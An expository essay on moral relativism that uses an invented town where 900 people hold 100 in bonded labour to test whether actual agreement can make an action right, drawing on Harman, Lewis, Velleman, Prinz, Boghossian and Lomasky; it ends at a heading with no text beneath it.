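# Moral relativism and whether social agreement can make an action right

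## The question and the terms it needs

Moral relativism is the view that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the standards of some group, such as a society or a culture. Moral objectivism is the view that some moral judgements are true absolutely, whatever any group accepts. The dispute goes back to ancient Greece. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* recounts a story from Herodotus in which the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what price would induce them to eat their dead fathers' bodies, as a people called the Callatiae did, and they refused at any price. He then asked some Callatiae whether they would burn their fathers' bodies, as Greeks did, and the suggestion horrified them. Relativism became a prominent topic only in the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), largely because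 the anthropologist Franz Boas and his students argued for it from their studies of other cultures. Philosophers who have since defended versions of it include Gilbert Harman, Jesse Prinz, David Velleman and David Wong.

One version of moral relativism holds that actions are right or wrong for a group according to what that group in fact accepts or has agreed to. This report calls this the actual-agreement view. In an invented town of 1,000 people, 900 accept a moral code (a set of moral rules and standards) under which the other 100 are held in bonded labour. The 100 must work for the rest to pay off debts and may not leave, and they reject the code. On the actual-agreement view, can the 900 be mistaken in thinking the practice right? If the 100 came to accept the code as well, would the practice become right?

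A relativist can say that the town has a code even though a tenth of its people reject it. Shelly Kagan, in *Relativism*, a chapter of his book *Answering Moral Skepticism*, compares a moral code with the grammar of Spanish in Mexico. Wide agreement among speakers fixes the grammar, although some would dispute particular rules. Speakers often misapply their own grammar, and the 900 could be mistaken about their own code in the same way, for instance by keeping a labourer bound after he had worked off a debt when the code says he may go. But it is hard to see how a whole community of speakers could have the wrong basic grammar, and Kagan argues that on the usual relativist reading a society cannot have the wrong basic code either. The interesting question about the 900 is therefore whether their basic standards could be wrong even if they know the facts and apply those standards correctly.

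### Three claims under one name

Writers use "relativism" for at least three claims. Descriptive relativism is the claim that societies disagree deeply about morality, and that these disagreements matter more than whatever the societies agree on. The Stanford entry defines metaethical relativism as the thesis that the truth or justification of moral judgements is "relative to the traditions, convictions, or practices of a group of persons". Normative relativism is a claim about conduct, usually that we should tolerate people who act on moral judgements we reject, and not interfere with them, at least where reasoning cannot settle the disagreement.

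Researchers still dispute how much societies disagree about morality. Most philosophers accept that even very deep disagreement would not directly establish the metaethical claim, which is what "moral relativism" normally means. The labels vary between authors. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, uses "normative moral relativism" for the thesis that different people can be subject to different ultimate moral demands, and that thesis has nothing to do with tolerance.

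Most philosophers think relativism does not require tolerance, though many people like it because they think it does. "People ought to be tolerant" is itself a moral judgement. If moral judgements are true only relative to a group's standards, this one is true for groups whose standards favour tolerance and false for others. Suppose a neighbouring town's code requires its people to free bonded labourers wherever they find them, by force if necessary. Relativism then makes a raid to free the labourers right for the neighbours in the same way that it makes the bonded labour right for the 900. A relativist could declare tolerance the single absolute moral truth, but would need to give a reason for the exception.

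Relativism does not imply tolerance without an extra moral premise. Wong's 1984 premise was that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. If relativism is true, this principle would rule out more interference. Someone who objects to another society's press restrictions, for example, may be able to appeal only to values that have no authority there. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wong derived the principle from Kant, who rejected relativism, and the argument has force only for people who already accept the principle. Wong later argued that any adequate morality must include a commitment to peaceful and non-coercive relations with those who disagree. That argument relies on what he thinks all moralities must share, so its support for tolerance does not come from the relativist part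 of his theory.

Objectivists can be tolerant too. Someone who thinks the 900 are simply wrong may still believe, on grounds that Locke or Mill would recognise, that outsiders should leave the town alone. Collier-Spruel and colleagues reported in 2019 that people who accept relativism tend to be somewhat more tolerant, but this correlation does not make relativism a reason for tolerance.

### What agreement might contribute

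In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. We can likewise ask whether the 900 agree on a moral judgement because it is true, or whether it is true because they agree on it. Agreement is a truth-maker if it makes the judgement true, and evidence if it only indicates a truth that would hold without it.

Objectivists can treat agreement as evidence. If several surveyors independently measure the same height for a mountain, their agreement is a good reason to believe the figure, but it doesn't make the mountain that high. Agreement among careful and well-informed people might support a moral judgement in a similar way. Objectivists can also question the quality of this evidence. The 900 profit from the labour of the 100, so an objectivist will discount their opinion of it. Someone who holds the actual-agreement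 view will find that objection irrelevant, because on that view the agreement of the 900 makes the practice right rather than serving as evidence that it is.

Agreement can also matter as a circumstance that changes what a fixed principle requires. Harman gives two examples. Jack is obligated to pay George ten dollars and Mary is not, because only Jack borrowed the money, and one principle about paying debts covers them both. Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary ought to drive on the right in France, yet both may be following the single principle that people should drive on the side that law and custom designate. Driving on the left is a convention, a regularity that people follow because they expect others to, where another regularity would also have worked. Similarly, if one person has promised to help and another has not, an objectivist can easily explain why their duties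 differ.

Harman turns the contrast into a test. His kind of relativism requires two people, A and B, and a moral demand D, such that:

- A is subject to D;
- B is not subject to D;
- B is subject to some moral demands;
- no demand that applies to both A and B explains the difference, given the differences in their situations.

The driving and debt cases fail on the last condition.

The same distinction appears in work on reasons for action generally. In *Giving Practical Reasons* (2011), David Enoch describes three ways of giving someone a reason. The epistemic way alerts them to a reason that already existed. The second merely triggers a reason, which a review on the legal site Jotwell explains as a new fact combining with an "ought" that already applied, such as never to spend so much that one cannot pay the rent. The third is more "robust", and Enoch finds it in requests. Agreement resembles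 the epistemic kind when it serves as evidence and the triggering kind when it serves as a circumstance.

This matters for the second question about the town. Suppose the fixed principle is that nobody may make people work against their will. If the 100 came to want the arrangement, the principle might no longer condemn it. An objectivist could then say that the practice had become permissible without conceding anything to relativism, because only the facts had changed, not the standard. So answering "yes" to the question does little to support relativism. The truth-maker claim is about the standard itself. If all 1,000 came to accept that some people may keep others bound even against their will, would their acceptance make that true?

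Relativism is awkward to state. The philosopher Richard Brandt gave as an example the principle that an action is wrong for a person if the moral principles recognised in that person's society imply that it is wrong. Harman replies that this is not clearly relativism, because the principle seems to apply to everyone, and so "Follow your society's code" resembles "drive on the side that custom designates". Some philosophers accept that relativism is comparable to ordinary moral principles. Sepielli, in *How Relativism Got Meta*, treats it, like utilitarianism, as a theory of what right and wrong depend on, which is well-being for the utilitarian and what people think for the relativist. Harman instead holds that whatever explains why a demand binds one person and not another need not be a moral demand, and may be only the requirement to be rational.

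Either way, the town's code still differs from driving customs. People follow driving customs to avoid collisions, so they would lose their reason to follow a custom that reliably caused them. The actual-agreement view doesn't base the town's code on any such purpose, so under that view the code can't be disqualified for serving a purpose badly.

### Whose group, and which neighbouring views

"Relative to a group" can mean the group of the person who acts or the group of the person who judges. MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons, "Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence"*, a handout on a paper by the philosopher David Lyons, illustrates the difference with an example in which Claudia has an abortion, Alice judges it wrong and Barbara judges it not wrong. Under agent's-group relativism, only the norms of Claudia's group count, so if she belongs to a single group, at most one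 of the judgements is correct. Under appraiser's-group relativism, each woman's judgement is assessed by her own group's norms, so both can be valid.

Lyons thought the appraiser's version was more open to a charge of incoherence, since it seems to allow that the abortion both was and was not wrong. Relativists usually answer that "wrong" implicitly refers to a set of standards, much as "it is raining" implicitly refers to a place. This answer removes the contradiction but makes it harder to say what Alice and Barbara disagree about.

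Suppose a traveller from a society that forbids bonded labour visits the town and says the 900 are acting wrongly. Her statement is false under agent's-group relativism, but true relative to her own standards under appraiser's-group relativism. An appraiser's-group relativist can therefore condemn slavery elsewhere without inconsistency, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, while denying that any neutral standpoint supports her judgement. The actual-agreement view is a form of agent's-group relativism, because it concerns what is right for the group that has agreed.

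A relativist still has to specify who belongs to the group. If the whole town is one group, the code of the 900 may make it wrong for the other 100 to run away, but if the 100 are a separate group, their own standards may permit it.

Three other positions reject objectivism. Subjectivism makes moral truth relative to each individual instead of to a group. Moral scepticism holds that nobody is ever justified in accepting or rejecting a moral judgement. Error theory, which J. L. Mackie defended, holds that moral judgements are all false because they attribute properties, such as wrongness, that nothing has. Unlike sceptics and error theorists, relativists think that people can be justified in their moral judgements and that many of those judgements are true, though only relative to a group.

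The word "objective" can mean only that a question has right and wrong answers, and relative moral facts could be objective in this sense. Kagan observes that facts about diet are relative to the eater, since one person needs more dairy food and another cannot tolerate it, yet there are right and wrong answers about what each should eat. Michael Wreen's *What Is Moral Relativism?* (2018) defends a definition of relativism that makes it compatible with objectivity and contrasts it with universalism and nihilism. Objectivists hold that some moral judgements are true whatever any group accepts, which is a stronger claim than that there are right answers.

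### The positions

The main views differ over whether agreement makes actions right and, if it does, which agreement counts. Some philosophers appeal to actual agreement. Harman, for example, ties a central class of moral judgements to agreements that people have implicitly made. Others let agreement count only within limits. Wong holds that several conflicting moralities can be true, but that human nature and the needs of cooperation rule out many others, so a society's acceptance of a morality does not guarantee its authority.

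On the ideal-agreement view, right actions are those that people would agree to under specified better conditions, such as full information. Hypothetical agreement has a similar role in coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a superintelligent AI act on the wishes people would agree on if they knew more and had reflected further. Objectivists who reject all of these views say that no agreement determines what is right, however good the conditions under which people reach it.

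| View | Can the 900 be wrong in their basic standards? | Would the practice become right if the 100 accepted the code? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual agreement, where a large majority is enough | No | It was right already |
| Actual agreement, where everyone affected must accept | Yes, while the 100 reject the code | Yes |
| Agreement within limits | Yes, if the code breaches a limit | Only if the code respects the limits |
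| Ideal agreement | Yes, if people would reject the code under better conditions | Only if people would also accept it under those conditions |
| No agreement settles it | Yes | Not because of the acceptance, though consent might change the circumstances |

The line between the last two rows is blurry. Suppose a society's true standards are those that its reasonable and well-informed members would accept. The Stanford entry raises the question of why only members should count, and not all reasonable and well-informed people. If all such people would accept the same standards, those standards would hold for every society, whatever it now accepts, and an objectivist could endorse them all. The two sides would then disagree only about Socrates' question, which is whether the standards are correct because informed people would accept them, or whether informed people would accept them because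 they are correct.

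## The case that agreement makes actions right

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates attributes to the sophist Protagoras an early version of the view that standards are correct because people accept them. On this view, whatever seems just to a city is just for that city, for as long as the city holds to it. Protagoras still thinks a wise adviser can help a city by getting it to regard more beneficial things as just. A city can therefore have harmful customs without being mistaken in believing that they are just.

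The American sociologist William Graham Sumner took a similar view in *Folkways* (1906). Folkways are the customs by which a group meets its recurring needs. Sumner thought that people's notion of right developed within these customs, so nobody has an independent notion to test them against. "In the folkways, whatever is, is right," he wrote. The anthropologist Ruth Benedict, one of Boas's students, wrote in 1934 that morality is "a convenient term for socially approved habits".

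These statements don't make clear how a fact about people's habits and feelings, such as most of the town approving of bonded labour, could give anyone a reason to act, let alone an obligation. Later philosophers have worked out much more detailed answers.

### How a convention can bind

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) explains how a group's habits can settle a question that had no answer beforehand, though Lewis did not write it to defend moral relativism. Suppose two farmers have neighbouring fields, one north of the other, with no marked boundary. A stream and an old hedge both run between the fields and cross halfway along, so either line would divide the land equally. If both farmers plough up to the same line, each gets a good harvest, worth 2 to him. If one follows the stream and the other the hedge, they ruin each other's crops at one end and leave a strip unused at the other, and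 both get 0. In each cell below, the northern farmer's payoff comes first.

| | Southern farmer follows the stream | Southern farmer follows the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Northern farmer follows the stream | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Northern farmer follows the hedge | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The two lines are equally good, so each farmer has to choose by predicting what the other will do. If the northern farmer thinks his neighbour will follow the stream with probability p, then following the stream is worth 2p to him and following the hedge is worth 2(1 − p). He should follow the stream whenever p is above one half, and the same reasoning applies to his neighbour.

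Suppose that one spring they both happen to plough up to the stream. The next spring, each has some reason to expect the other to do so again, and so a reason to do it himself. Each year they repeat this, the expectation grows stronger, and they never need to discuss it. Roughly, Lewis counts a regularity as a convention when everyone follows it, everyone expects the others to follow it, everyone prefers to follow it if the others do, and all of this is common knowledge. The farmers would have ploughed up to the hedge just as willingly if each had expected the other to.

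There was no fact about where the boundary ran until the farmers began ploughing. Their habits made the stream the correct boundary, although no earlier standard favoured it. A newcomer who bought the southern field and ploughed up to the hedge would now have the boundary wrong.

However, the game only shows that the newcomer has a self-interested reason to respect the stream. Lewis kept words like "ought" out of his definition, though he thought people usually believe they ought to follow their conventions, partly because breaking one goes against what everyone else involved prefers. An objectivist will treat the boundary like the custom of driving on the left and say the "ought" comes from a fixed principle against frustrating other people for no good reason.

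The farmers' interests also coincide, whereas people need morality most where their interests conflict. Suppose instead that the stream would be worth 3 to the northern farmer and 1 to the southern farmer, and the hedge would be worth 1 to the northern farmer and 3 to the southern. Each still does better by choosing the same line as the other, since a mismatch is worth 0 to both, so either line could become a convention. But they now want different conventions, and the outcome may depend on which of them could better withstand a ruined harvest. Harman's theory of morality is about agreements of this kind.

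### Harman's inner judgements

Harman published the theory in 1975 as "Moral Relativism Defended", and *Una defensa del relativismo moral* (2015) is a Spanish translation. He holds that morality arises when a group of people reach an implicit agreement about their relations with one another. People have an agreement in his sense when each intends to keep to some plan or set of principles, on the understanding that the others intend to do so too. He counts settled habits as intentions. A person is party to the agreement exactly as long as he has the intention, so he need not have joined at any particular time.

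Harman holds that "wrong" implicitly refers to the standards of an agreement. He compares the word with "large." A dog can be large for a Chihuahua without being large for a dog, and he thinks it makes no more sense to ask whether an action is simply wrong than whether a dog is simply large.

He applies this only to what he calls inner judgements, which say that a person ought or ought not to have done something, or that it was right or wrong of them to do it. The theory doesn't cover judgements that someone is evil or that an institution is unjust. In the 1975 paper, he neither affirms nor denies that some moralities are objectively better than others.

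His argument has roughly four steps:

1. If a speaker judges that a person morally ought to do something, the speaker implies that the person has reasons to do it, and endorses those reasons.
2. Reasons for acting come from a person's goals, desires or intentions. Being rational is not enough to supply them.
3. The speaker is therefore assuming that the person shares certain motivating attitudes with the speaker and the audience.
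4. These attitudes are intentions to keep an agreement.

Harman supports the first step with examples in which an inner judgement sounds odd. In one, a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated was raised to respect members of the "family" and despise everyone else. His job is to kill a bank manager, Bernard J. Ortcutt, and he would only be amused if we argued that he ought not to do it. Harman claims that it would be a misuse of language to say that he ought not to kill Ortcutt, or that it would be wrong of him, because we would be implying that our moral considerations carry some weight with him. We can still call him a criminal and set the police on him. We can also say that his action is wrong and that such killings ought not to happen, because we are then evaluating an event without making any claim about his reasons.

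Harman treats Hitler in the same way. "It was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews" sounds too weak to him, while "Hitler was evil" and "what Hitler did was wrong" do not. His explanation is that Hitler seems "beyond the motivational reach of the relevant moral considerations". He uses Stalin, who was also responsible for mass murder, to argue that the first sentence doesn't sound weak just because the crime was so terrible. Someone might believe that Stalin dreaded the deaths his policies would cause but went ahead, in anguish, because he expected a worse disaster otherwise. That person could naturally say that it was still wrong of Stalin to do it, because on this favourable picture Stalin does not seem beyond the reach of those moral considerations.

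The favourable picture also makes Stalin less monstrous, and milder words might suit him for that reason alone, which complicates the comparison. In a 1979 reply, *Harman's Moral Relativism*, Loren Lomasky maintains that the enormity of Hitler's crimes is enough to make the remark sound misplaced, whatever we think could have moved him. He also points out that we could tell the gangster, "You ought to kill Ortcutt", on the grounds that everyone has a job to do. The gangster would understand this and probably agree. If that sentence makes sense, its denial should too. It also isn't odd to say "he ought not to kill Ortcutt" to a third person who is horrified by murder but also thinks that people should honour their contracts. Lomasky concludes that telling the gangster he ought not to kill is merely pointless, because it will have no effect on him.

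I take the structure of the moral "ought" next, since Harman uses it to make relativism precise.

Harman writes the moral "ought" as "Ought (A, D, C, M)", a relation between an agent A, a type of act D, considerations C and motivating attitudes M. It means roughly that, given A's attitudes M and the considerations C, D is the course of action for A that the best reasons support. Any moral theory needs C. Someone might say that, considering your promise, you ought to attend a meeting, but that, considering you are a dead man's only living relative, you ought to go to his funeral. M makes the theory relativist. Speakers usually leave M unstated because they assume that everyone present shares the attitudes, but they can make it explicit. Harman's example is a person who says that as a Christian one ought to turn the other cheek, and then proposes to hit back. That speaker invokes a morality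 without endorsing it, so Harman does not count the remark as an inner judgement.

In the 1975 paper Harman assumed that rationality alone can't supply a motive, and set aside Kant's view that it can. He gave more of an argument in 1978. A legal demand applies to everyone in a territory, even if they have no reason to obey it. But Harman thinks a moral demand gives a person a compelling reason to act, so it applies only to people who accept it, or would accept it if not for ignorance of the facts, unfinished reasoning or a non-moral mental defect such as irrationality. He believes some professional criminals reject the demand not to kill without any such failing.

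Lomasky's points about language don't defeat this version of the argument. Harman can grant that "he ought not to kill Ortcutt" makes sense but say that it is false, because the gangster has no reason to refrain. But the argument still needs the link between obligation and motive. William Frankena criticised that link, distinguishing reasons that justify an act from reasons that would motivate someone to do it. An obligation might need only the justifying kind. Harman replied that there was no evidence for two senses of "reason". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, many philosophers would say that a moral judgement can apply to people whether or not it motivates them, and Wong, himself a relativist, also criticises the link. Anyone who rejects the link can say that the gangster ought not to kill Ortcutt, and so need not accept this argument for relativism.

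### Bargaining between the strong and the weak

Even if moral judgements presuppose shared motives, those motives might be sympathy or benevolence. Harman hypothesises that they are instead intentions to keep an agreement, but admits that he can't prove it. His main evidence is that this would explain why most people think the duty not to harm others is stricter than the duty to help them. Most of us believe that a doctor must not cut up one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, though we also believe that doctors should save as many patients as they can. This is puzzling if morality comes from sympathy, since five people will die in place of one.

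Suppose instead that morality is a compromise between people with different amounts of power and wealth. Everyone would gain from a strict rule against harming others, so everyone could accept one. But if a strict rule of mutual aid would require a rich man to give forty days' work a year and bring him two days' help in return, he will resist it, however much the poor want it. The likely result is a weaker rule, perhaps to help in emergencies when doing so requires little sacrifice. The parties reach this compromise without sitting down to negotiate. Each forms intentions that depend on what the others seem willing to do, and they adjust until their intentions fit together.

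Lomasky doubts that this bargain would produce any duty to help, because even a weak one would leave the rich worse off. Harman could answer that the poor can make their own restraint conditional on getting some help. The rich may also need help themselves, for example if they fall into a river. Lomasky reports a more awkward objection by Christopher New. Suppose one person is strong but poor and another is weak but rich. The rich person would welcome a rule against harm, but the poor person would do better without it, because he has little to fear from the rich person and could take his property by force. If some people would lose by a rule against harm, as others would by a rule of mutual aid, the bargain no longer explains why the rule against harm is stricter.

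Thomas Hobbes, from whom Harman takes part of his theory, offers a reply. Hobbes thought that even the weakest person could kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others, so the strong need protection too. This is plausible for human beings, though not for an agent so powerful that nobody could threaten it. It gives strong people a reason to agree to some rule against harm, but that rule might be less strict than the one most people accept, because the strong would still need it less than the weak do.

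Lomasky also offers a rival explanation, based on the natural rights that John Locke defended. On this view, people have their own lives to lead, and rights protect them from interference. There are a limited number of ways to violate someone's rights, so a person can plan a life that avoids them all. But people can need help in indefinitely many ways, depending on what they want and do. Someone with a strict duty to help whenever the benefit exceeded the burden would always have to be ready to help, and could never count on finishing his own projects. Anyone who values people's control over their own lives therefore has good reason to make the duty not to harm stricter than the duty to help, even if no one has bargained over these duties.

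Harman (1980), in *Moral Relativism as a Foundation for Natural Rights*, replied that relativism is compatible with the theory of natural rights and is the only plausible foundation for it. Lomasky, in *Relativism and Rights*, answered that he had aimed only to show that Harman had given no convincing reason to abandon relativism's rivals, not to refute relativism itself.

Lomasky seems to be right about the harm/help evidence. Both theories explain why people believe that harm is worse than failing to help, so the belief gives us no reason to prefer one theory to the other. Explaining why people hold a belief also differs from explaining what would make it true. Harman says that he is explaining this feature of our morality, not endorsing it. An objectivist could accept the whole bargaining story as a history of how people came to hold the belief and still ask whether they are correct. To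 explain what would make the belief true, Harman needs his account of inner judgements, on which "ought" can only be about the reasons that people's shared intentions give them. The bargaining story therefore supports relativism only for someone who already finds that account plausible.

Harman also draws on Hobbes's observation that people can't rationally undertake not to defend their own lives, because they know they would try to save themselves anyway. If morality consists of intentions, this explains why people believe they have a right of self-defence that they cannot give away, a right that Harman thinks utilitarians have never satisfactorily justified. The wrongness of cruelty to animals looks like a counterexample, since nobody has reached an agreement with animals. Harman replies that people extend concern to animals for the sake of coherence, because it would be arbitrary to avoid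 cruelty to humans alone. He adds that coherence is a fairly weak force by itself, which would explain why people's attitudes to animals waver.

### Local moralities and moral feelings

J. David Velleman defends a kind of relativism that does not depend on a bargain. Drawing on ethnography and history, he claims that communities differ in the types of action available to their members. Nobody can castle in a society without chess, however they move pieces of wood. Similarly, a man in the town can "work off a bond" or "abscond" only because the town has bonded labour. Velleman thinks that reasons for acting arise because people who live together need to make sense of one another, so no reasons are independent of a community's perspective. Two communities may deal with the same basic themes of morality in incompatible ways without strictly contradicting each other, because they lack a common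 set of action types, and each morality is valid only locally.

Velleman's account explains why people would share a morality even where nobody has anything to bargain with, but it is less clear that sharing a code makes it right. A labourer who absconds knows what he is doing, and so do the people who chase him. The 100 and the 900 can understand one another while disagreeing about whether anyone should be bound, so mutual intelligibility doesn't seem to show that the 900 are right.

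Jesse Prinz bases his relativism on feelings. He holds that an action is morally wrong if and only if some observer has a sentiment of disapproval towards it, and right if and only if some observer has a sentiment of approval. His evidence includes psychological studies that link moral judgements with emotions. Since people often feel differently about the same action, one person can truly say "this is right" while another truly says "this is wrong". Prinz avoids Harman's difficulty with Hitler, because a speaker who disapproves of what Hitler did can truly say that it was wrong of him, whatever Hitler himself cared about.

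On Prinz's theory, if the 900 approve of bonded labour and the 100 disapprove, each side speaks truly about it, and the larger number of people on one side makes no difference. Upbringing may give most members of a society similar feelings, and their moral judgements will then agree, but the feelings make the judgements true, rather than the agreement. The theory therefore supports relativism more than it supports the actual-agreement view. Many philosophers would also deny that right and wrong depend on our sentiments at all.

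### Whether people need moral concepts first

In *Relativism*, Maria Baghramian and Annalisa Coliva object that people could not create a morality by agreement, because they would already need one to agree. Harman had compared moralities to versions of football. Whether a player deserves a penalty depends on which version the teams are playing, and people made up the rules. Baghramian and Coliva reply that people can invent football without already having football concepts, but can negotiate about morality only if they already understand words like "good" and "evil" and know how to apply them. If so, it is doubtful that moral values are purely a product of agreement.

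Paul Boghossian is also a critic of relativism and accepts most of their case against it, but he thinks this argument fails. In *Establishing Moral Norms by Convention*, he compares the argument to one W. V. Quine made about logic in 1936. Some philosophers had claimed that logical truths hold by convention. Quine replied that because there are infinitely many valid inferences, people would have to adopt general conventions, such as "all inferences of this form are valid". But to understand and apply a convention like that, they would already need logical concepts such as "all" and "if".

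Boghossian's first reply is that people can establish a norm without stating it. They can punish those who do a certain thing, teach children not to do it, and encourage one another to feel anger or resentment towards anyone who does. He argues that something like this must be possible because language is conventional, and the first speakers could not have set up its conventions by talking. Lewis had tried to explain how people could set up conventions without language. On this reply, a moral convention starts as a practice, which people may or may not later put into words.

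Baghramian and Coliva could question the mention of resentment, because resenting someone arguably means thinking that he has wronged you, which already involves a moral concept. Boghossian might rely on anger and punishment alone, but it would then be less obvious that the result was a moral practice and not just a way of deterring people.

His second reply doesn't depend on this. Even if people need moral concepts before they can agree on a morality, this would limit what they could agree on only if having the concepts meant already having beliefs about which acts are right or wrong. Boghossian thinks it doesn't. To have the concept "wrong" is to know that it is used to criticise an act in a distinctively moral way, with ties to blame and resentment. He adapts an argument from G. E. Moore to show this. A person could understand "wrong" fully and still wonder whether it is wrong to torture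 someone for amusement. We would be appalled by the question, but we wouldn't conclude that the person had failed to learn the word, as we would with someone who wondered whether a quadrilateral has four sides. People who had only the concepts could therefore establish any moral norms they liked. Boghossian remarks that the rules of football are more restricted, since a game in which players mostly used their hands would not be football.

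Boghossian also considers the possibility that people are born with some moral beliefs. Harman had suggested that humans might share an innate core of morality, which different societies develop differently, as they do with the innate basis of language. Baghramian and Coliva see this as a major concession. Boghossian answers that beliefs evolution has built into everyone could still all be false, as Mackie's error theory implies, so they would not show that there are objective values. But he accepts that the relativist would have to give up the claim that convention establishes every moral norm. That is a real loss for the actual-agreement view, because agreement could not make the inborn part of morality correct.

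Boghossian successfully answers the charge that a morality by agreement could never get started. He doesn't show, or claim to show, that any morality did start that way or that conventions make moral judgements true. The argument from Moore also creates a difficulty for relativists. If someone can understand "wrong" and still wonder whether torture is wrong, they can also wonder whether a practice that everybody has agreed to is wrong. Agreement would then be no part of the word's meaning. A relativist could still hold that agreement is what in fact makes actions wrong, but would need an argument that did not rely on how people use moral language.

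### The verdict on the town

Harman doesn't say what share of the town must accept a code for it to count as the town's code. An agreement binds the people who are party to it, so his verdict depends on whether the 100 are party to the agreement.

Suppose first that the labourers are outsiders. They know the facts, have thought the matter through and reject the code, so its demands do not apply to them. If a labourer runs away, the 900 can call him an outlaw, but they can't correctly say it was wrong of him to go. The 900's agreement may still limit what they can do to outsiders, since Harman allows that an agreement can include terms for dealing with people who have not joined it. But if nothing in the agreement counts against forcing outsiders to work, it is not wrong of the 900 to keep the labourers bound. A visitor could still say that the institution is unjust and ought not to exist,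 because these are not inner judgements.

The 100 might instead be parties to most of the town's morality, sharing its rules about violence, promises and honest dealing and rejecting only those about bonded labour. Bonded labour could then violate principles that both groups share. If it did, it would be wrong of the 900 to continue it, by standards they already accept.

Universal acceptance would not necessarily make the practice right either. Harman imagines a society where everyone, including the slaves, accepts hereditary slavery. The society's other moral principles, together with the facts, imply that nobody should own slaves, but a myth that slaves are less than human hides the inconsistency. Harman says the owners may be obliged to free their slaves even in relation to their existing agreement. Similarly, if the 100 came to accept the town's code, the 900 could still be obliged to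 end the practice.

He contrasts this with a slave-holding society whose agreement contains nothing against slavery. The owners there could know all the facts and still have no obligation, in relation to that agreement, to free anyone. Harman thinks such a society is unlikely, because treating people differently according to whether they were born slave or free is arbitrary, and the desire for coherent attitudes will count somewhat against it. But the owners' interests and their attachment to existing arrangements may outweigh that desire. The slaves can change this by organising and threatening to rebel, which may make it rational for the owners to reach a wider agreement that includes them. So if the town resembled this society, whether the 900 ought to free the 100 could depend on how much trouble the 100 could cause.

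## Dissenters, unequal bargains and limits on what can be agreed

Relativists who deny that any morality binds everyone must still show that a local morality binds anyone. Velleman accepts this burden. In a chapter reproduced in LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, he argues that relativists must show that being wrong for a particular community is a way of being morally wrong, just as being tall for a member of a short people is a way of being physically tall. On the actual-agreement view, a local morality gets its authority from being accepted. Critics doubt that acceptance can give it that authority, especially where some people reject the code or had little choice about accepting it.

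### The dissenter

Suppose Ada, one of the 900, says nobody should have to work in bondage for a debt. The other 899 disagree. If the code makes bonded labour right, Ada seems to be wrong by definition, like someone who insists that "table" is the English word for a chair.

The relativist's best reply is that people can misapply their own moral code, as speakers can misapply their own grammar. If the code's fundamental standards determine what is right, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, there may be moral truths that nobody in a society has noticed. Suppose the town's fundamental standards include a rule that nobody may suffer for another person's fault, and some of the labourers inherited their bonds from their parents. Ada could then be right about the inherited bonds even if everyone else thinks she is wrong, because her view would follow from the town's own standards.

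This covers many real reformers, who usually appeal to something their audience already believes. It doesn't help a dissenter who rejects the fundamental standards. Suppose the town's deepest standard is that a creditor's claim comes before a debtor's liberty, and Ada thinks the debtor's liberty should come first. She knows what the code implies but denies that this settles the matter. If a large majority is enough to determine the code, she is wrong until enough people join her, and then she becomes right, although her reasons haven't changed. An objectivist will find this backwards, because her converts joined her believing she was already right.

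Harman doesn't have to call Ada wrong, since on his theory the code doesn't bind someone who rejects it with full knowledge. But then the town's rule against theft wouldn't bind a man who knowingly rejects it either. A relativist could instead appeal to what well-informed people would accept, but that replaces actual agreement with ideal agreement.

### Which group's code

A person can belong to a nation, a religion, an ethnic group and a profession whose codes may conflict. Suppose 300 of the 900 also belong to a church that forbids its members to hold anyone for debt. If one of them buys a labourer's bond, he acts rightly by the town's code and wrongly by the church's. The actual-agreement view doesn't determine which verdict should guide him.

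According to the Stanford entry, there seems to be no objective way to divide the world into the groups that matter, and the choice of group is itself morally significant. The 900 have an interest in treating the whole town as one group, while the 100 have an interest in treating themselves as a separate people. If choosing between these divisions requires a moral reason, that reason can't simply come from a group's code, because the two sides still disagree about whose code counts.

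Discussions of relativism often obscure this problem by describing communities as complete and internally harmonious. Sodoma (2019), in *Moral Relativism and the Possibility of Moral Progress*, argues that this picture is inaccurate and that relativists can do without it. But the more realistically relativists describe communities, the more often they will face cases like the church member's.

A relativist might reply that the law allows similar conflicts. A Catholic in France is subject to both French law and Church law, and if these conflict he has two legal verdicts. The relativist can likewise accept that an action is sometimes both morally right and morally wrong for one person. This seems coherent, but it gives the church member no guidance when he most needs it. He could follow whichever code he accepts more deeply, but then moral truth would depend on his personal commitments, and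 relativism would become subjectivism. Many relativists want to avoid that because they think a chief advantage of their view is that it makes morality more than individual opinion.

### Unequal bargains

Some agreements reflect little more than one side's power over the other. Suppose a landowner and a labourer can produce 100 sacks of grain a year together, or 40 each alone. Cooperation adds 20 sacks, and splitting that gain equally gives them 50 each. Now suppose that before they bargain, the landowner fences off the common land the labourer relied on, so that the labourer could produce only 10 alone. Cooperation now adds 50, and an equal split leaves the landowner with 65 sacks and the labourer with 35. The labourer would be foolish to refuse, since he would then have only 10. But he gets 15 fewer sacks a year because of the fence, and it is hard to see why his acceptance should make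 the new terms right.

The Stanford entry makes the same point about societies in which a few members hold great power. It might be prudent for the others to agree to the standards they are offered, but it isn't obvious that their agreement would give those standards any moral authority.

Harman can reply that giving in is different from agreeing. A labourer who obeys only because guards patrol the road doesn't intend to keep to the code, so it doesn't bind him. This reply works well in the crudest cases, but less well for a labourer who has given up hope of anything better and now sincerely intends to work off his bond and expects the others to do the same. He does count as a party to the agreement. So the more thoroughly the 900 close off the labourers' alternatives, the stronger their claim may become that the labourers ought to stay.

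A relativist can also ask where the critic's standard of fair bargaining comes from. Our own morality condemns agreements made under duress, but for a relativist this is just another local standard. And if inequality always invalidated agreements, few existing moralities would have any authority, since most developed among people with unequal power. This reply is consistent, but the 900 could give the same reply to the 100. Anyone who finds it unacceptable coming from the 900 has a reason to look for a standard of fairness that doesn't come from a bargain.

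### Why anyone should keep an agreement

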